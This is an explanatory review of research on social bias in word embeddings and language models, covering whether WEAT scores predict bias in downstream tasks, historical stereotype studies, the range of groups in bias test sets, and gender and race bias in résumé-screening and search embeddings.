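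In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten language models to imagine who had written each of 40 childlike phrases, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure. They scored the answers from 0 (always the stereotyped gender) to 1 (always the opposite one). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.31 on feminine phrases and 0.01 on masculine ones, so it sometimes attributed feminine phrases to boys but almost never attributed masculine phrases to girls. Mistral Small 4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.16 on feminine phrases and 0.39 on masculine ones. Five of the ten models showed no significant difference between the two.

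They also asked the models how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1 and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7, regardless of the victim's gender.

Static vectors had agreed with one another much more closely. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, the gender associations of jobs in word2vec and GloVe had a correlation of 0.81, although the two were trained on different text. An earlier study of GPT models, which used the same two tasks, attributed their bias to later training on human feedback rather than to the original text. If that's right, tests of a model's answers reveal more about the developer's choices than about the language people use. The results may also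 go out of date with the next version. Bolzoni and Capraro repeated each dilemma 50 times in the same words, so they measured how consistent a model is but not whether rewording a question would change its answer.

### Does bias in vectors predict bias in tasks?

Much of the research on debiasing assumed that lowering an intrinsic score would make programs fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, could find no earlier study that had confirmed this. They counted 34 conference papers from 2020 alone that used the WEAT or the SEAT. Their experiment worked like this:

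1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors on Wikipedia or on tweets.
2. Make the vectors less biased or more biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving words in the finished vectors.
3. Calculate the WEAT score.
4. Use the vectors to train a program that resolves pronouns or detects hate speech, and measure how much better it works for one group than for another.
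5. Repeat this with different amounts of bias and see whether the two measures rise and fall together.

They did this for pronouns in English and for hate speech in English and Spanish. Each combination of task, association test, type of vector and type of error counted as one comparison, making 32 in total. If the WEAT were a dependable guide, all 32 should have shown a clear positive correlation.

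None of the three tasks showed a consistent correlation between the WEAT score and the program's bias. The pronoun task showed a moderate positive correlation for word2vec and none for fastText. The English hate speech task showed no overall correlation, though one measure of the program's bias rose with the WEAT score when the researchers had edited the finished vectors and fell when they had edited the training text. The Spanish results, which covered bias against women and migrants, showed no overall positive correlation either.

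The results differed even between unedited vectors, though both kinds were trained on English tweets. With fastText, the program's precision (the share of its hate-speech labels that were right) was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

### A reply with matched words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two kinds of measure had been testing different biases. The WEAT lists were about subjects such as mathematics and the arts, but the pronoun task was about jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors and took the WEAT's words from the task itself. These are the ranges of correlations they found:

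| Task | Words taken from the task | Standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matching words, the WEAT predicted bias in the pronoun task very well. It still didn't predict bias in hate-speech detection, perhaps because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the program has to consider more than single words.

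The high correlations also need care, because Katô and Miyao used the matched words, along with similar ones, to change how biased the vectors were. Moving "secretary" toward "she" raises the WEAT score for secretaries and makes a program that relies on those vectors more likely to link "she" to a secretary. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the vectors affect the task, but weaker evidence that the WEAT could rank vectors that nobody had altered in this way. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program scored about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao warn against using the WEAT in place of the task.

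Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias in tasks when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. The correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure used a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some intrinsic measures tracked bias in classifying people's occupations much more closely than others, but it compared only five models.

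An intrinsic score seems most useful when it comes from the same words or data as the task. But anyone who has that data can usually run the task itself, so they have little practical reason to rely on the score.

How far the field has moved to extrinsic measures depends partly on which measures count as extrinsic. Gupta and colleagues classify fill-in-the-blank tests as extrinsic, while *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) calls StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs intrinsic. These tests use a model's preferences between words or sentences rather than its internal vectors, but nobody gains or loses anything from the result. Some of the apparent shift is therefore a change from one way of measuring stereotypes to another.

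Hiring audits are a clearer case. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of résumés, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and calculated:

race gap = (share of white applicants called back − share of Black applicants called back) × 100

This is much like Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, with language models in place of employers. It measures decisions directly, so researchers don't have to argue that distances between word vectors could eventually affect hiring.

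### Vectors as historical evidence

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise engineers to stop relying on the WEAT, but they still recommend it for describing bias in human writing. They point out that researchers first used the test to show that vectors reproduce findings from psychology, and only later came to treat it as a predictor of bias, through "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

Social scientists had started using vectors as evidence by 2017, so this is a second line of research more than a late change of purpose. In a study of 100 years of American stereotypes, published in a journal in 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared vectors from different decades with census figures. They found that the vectors changed in step with who did which jobs. The vectors also reflected the women's movement of the 1960s and Asian immigration to the United States.

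In 2022, Tessa Charlesworth, Aylin Caliskan and Mahzarin Banaji extended the approach to English-language books from 1800 to 1999. They covered 14 groups, including Irish, Native American, old, young, fat, thin, rich and poor people. At least half of the words most closely associated with a group changed from one decade to the next, but the words' average pleasantness stayed much the same. That suggests people can replace an old stereotype without thinking any better of the group. Historians also have reason to be careful with tests of pleasantness, which would have missed most of the change.

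Historical studies cover a wider range of groups than most work on debiasing, perhaps because historians aren't trying to remove bias and so don't need paired words such as "she" and "he". They do have to show that the vectors reflect what people thought, which is difficult. In the study of twentieth-century Japanese text, the scores matched women's share of jobs only weakly.

Engineers have found a similar use for the WEAT. *BhashaKritika* applied it to machine-written Hindi text meant for training language models. The static vectors serve to check the text for stereotypes before a model learns from it, rather than as part of a product.

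### Did the range of groups widen?

The newer test sets cover more groups. The original WEAT tests dealt with race, gender, age and illness. StereoSet covers gender, race, religion and profession, while CrowS-Pairs and the question set BBQ each cover nine kinds of attribute. HolisticBias (2022) has more than 600 descriptions of people, grouped into 13 categories.

Researchers don't always use every attribute in a test set. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) used HolisticBias only to compare men with women and white people with Black people. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) ran BBQ but chose to report its gender identity score. A count of the attributes in a test set can therefore overstate how many of them researchers study.

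Gender no longer dominates the test items. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) collected 1,018 pairings of a group with a stereotype, such as young people with a lack of work ethic, and sorted them into nine categories. Race and colour had 359 pairings, nationality 126, socioeconomic status 112, gender 102, and disability, the smallest category, 45.

The new groups sometimes get very few test items. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tests for stereotypes about gender, race, religion, nationality, age and caste. It used 2,497 translated items, but the researchers added only 21 of their own about caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration. A native speaker had checked only the Hindi versions of those 21.

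Work on India has gone furthest beyond the American categories. *FairI Tales* (2025) tests caste, religion, region and tribe, and *IndiCASA* (2025) uses sentence embeddings to measure bias about caste, religion, disability, gender and socioeconomic status. *AmchiBias* (2026) covers groups in the Indian state of Goa, in English and in Konkani, the local language. In English, five models chose the stereotyped sentence about caste 54% to 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, and three of the results were significant. Scores in Konkani were close to 50%. The researchers suggest that the models may not know local names for castes, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin. If so, the low scores would reflect poor knowledge of Konkani, much as the pronoun "xe" had a poor vector because it was rare.

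One of the newest studies, *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026), tested six models for gender, racial and religious bias using 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Religion had the largest imbalance in all 24 combinations of model and language. The posts differ between categories, so the sizes of the imbalances aren't strictly comparable, but the result doesn't support giving gender most of the attention on the grounds that models are most biased there.

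### Embeddings in search and hiring

Embeddings are still widely used. A text-embedding model turns a whole document into one vector, and a search program ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's vector. Recruiters can rank résumés against a job description in the same way.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three such models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. The study added names to the résumés and checked whether the résumés closest to a job description came equally from each group. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons the models favoured the other group every time. Gender mattered mostly among the Black names, where the models favoured women. GloVe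 had likewise placed Black women's names closer to pleasant words than Black men's.

These figures, including the 85.1%, depend heavily on which names are used, and also on the length of the résumés. In one set, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the US population. Wilson and Caliskan found that matching the names by frequency in a different way could change whether the models favoured white or Black names in most tests. Shorter résumés, in which the name makes up more of the text, could raise the number of biased results by 22.2%.

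Other researchers have asked how much a vector reveals about a person. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 artificial applicant profiles, half of them men's and half women's. They trained a program to predict each applicant's gender from the vector for a short biography and some facts about qualifications. They then removed names, pronouns and titles from the biographies and tried again. These are results for five of their nine embedding models:

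| Embedding model | Correct with the original text | Correct after removing gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| fastText | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 77.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97.7% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |

The newest and largest model reveals slightly more than GloVe. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports a similar result for the same OpenAI model on real admissions documents. Given one woman's file and one man's, a program using the model's vectors correctly identified which was which 99.6% of the time.

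A vector that reveals gender isn't necessarily unfair, since it ought to record that a biography contains the word "she". It can lead to unfair results when a program also learns from biased decisions. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained a scoring program on scores that were deliberately biased against women, then looked at the 100 applicants with the highest fair scores. With the original biographies, the program put 90% to 98% of the men in this group in its own top 100, but only 35% to 47% of the women. Removing gendered words narrowed the gap, to 78% to 86% of the men and 61% to 71% of the women. This helped more than training the program to ignore gender.

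Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, examined six embedding models of the kind used to match people with jobs. Yadav mainly measured how similar men's and women's biographies are within each of 28 professions. The average similarity fell from 0.776 to 0.599 in a model retrained by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Yadav counts this as an increase in bias, but the average also falls when a model spreads all its vectors further apart. When Yadav adjusted for the overall layout of the vectors, the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed. The evidence that distillation increases bias is weak, though the StereoSet results provide some support.

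Part of the gender signal comes from something very like a static embedding. A language model first looks up a fixed vector for each word or part of a word, and only later layers take the context into account. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced what happens in five search models when a document's wording changes from male to female or neutral. The difference was already present in the fixed vectors, and a few later components passed it on. These components also helped match the query's words to the document's, so removing the gender signal there could make the search results worse.

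*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that giving language models retrieved documents increased gender bias in their answers to English questions. The increase appeared with all three retrieval methods tested, including one that matches words without using embeddings, so it may depend more on the documents than on the embeddings used to retrieve them.

The work on these embedding models covers few groups. Three of the five studies of search, hiring and admissions test only gender. Wilson and Caliskan also test race, for Black and white people. Yadav adds race and religion, but with only 79 test items on religion and no significant result. None of the five tests age, disability, sexual orientation or class. *What is in a name?* (2025), which found that embedding models can treat shared character names as more important than a shared plot, also describes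 earlier research as mostly about gender, geography, race and religion. Chen and colleagues leave open whether age and race pass through a search model in the same way as gender.
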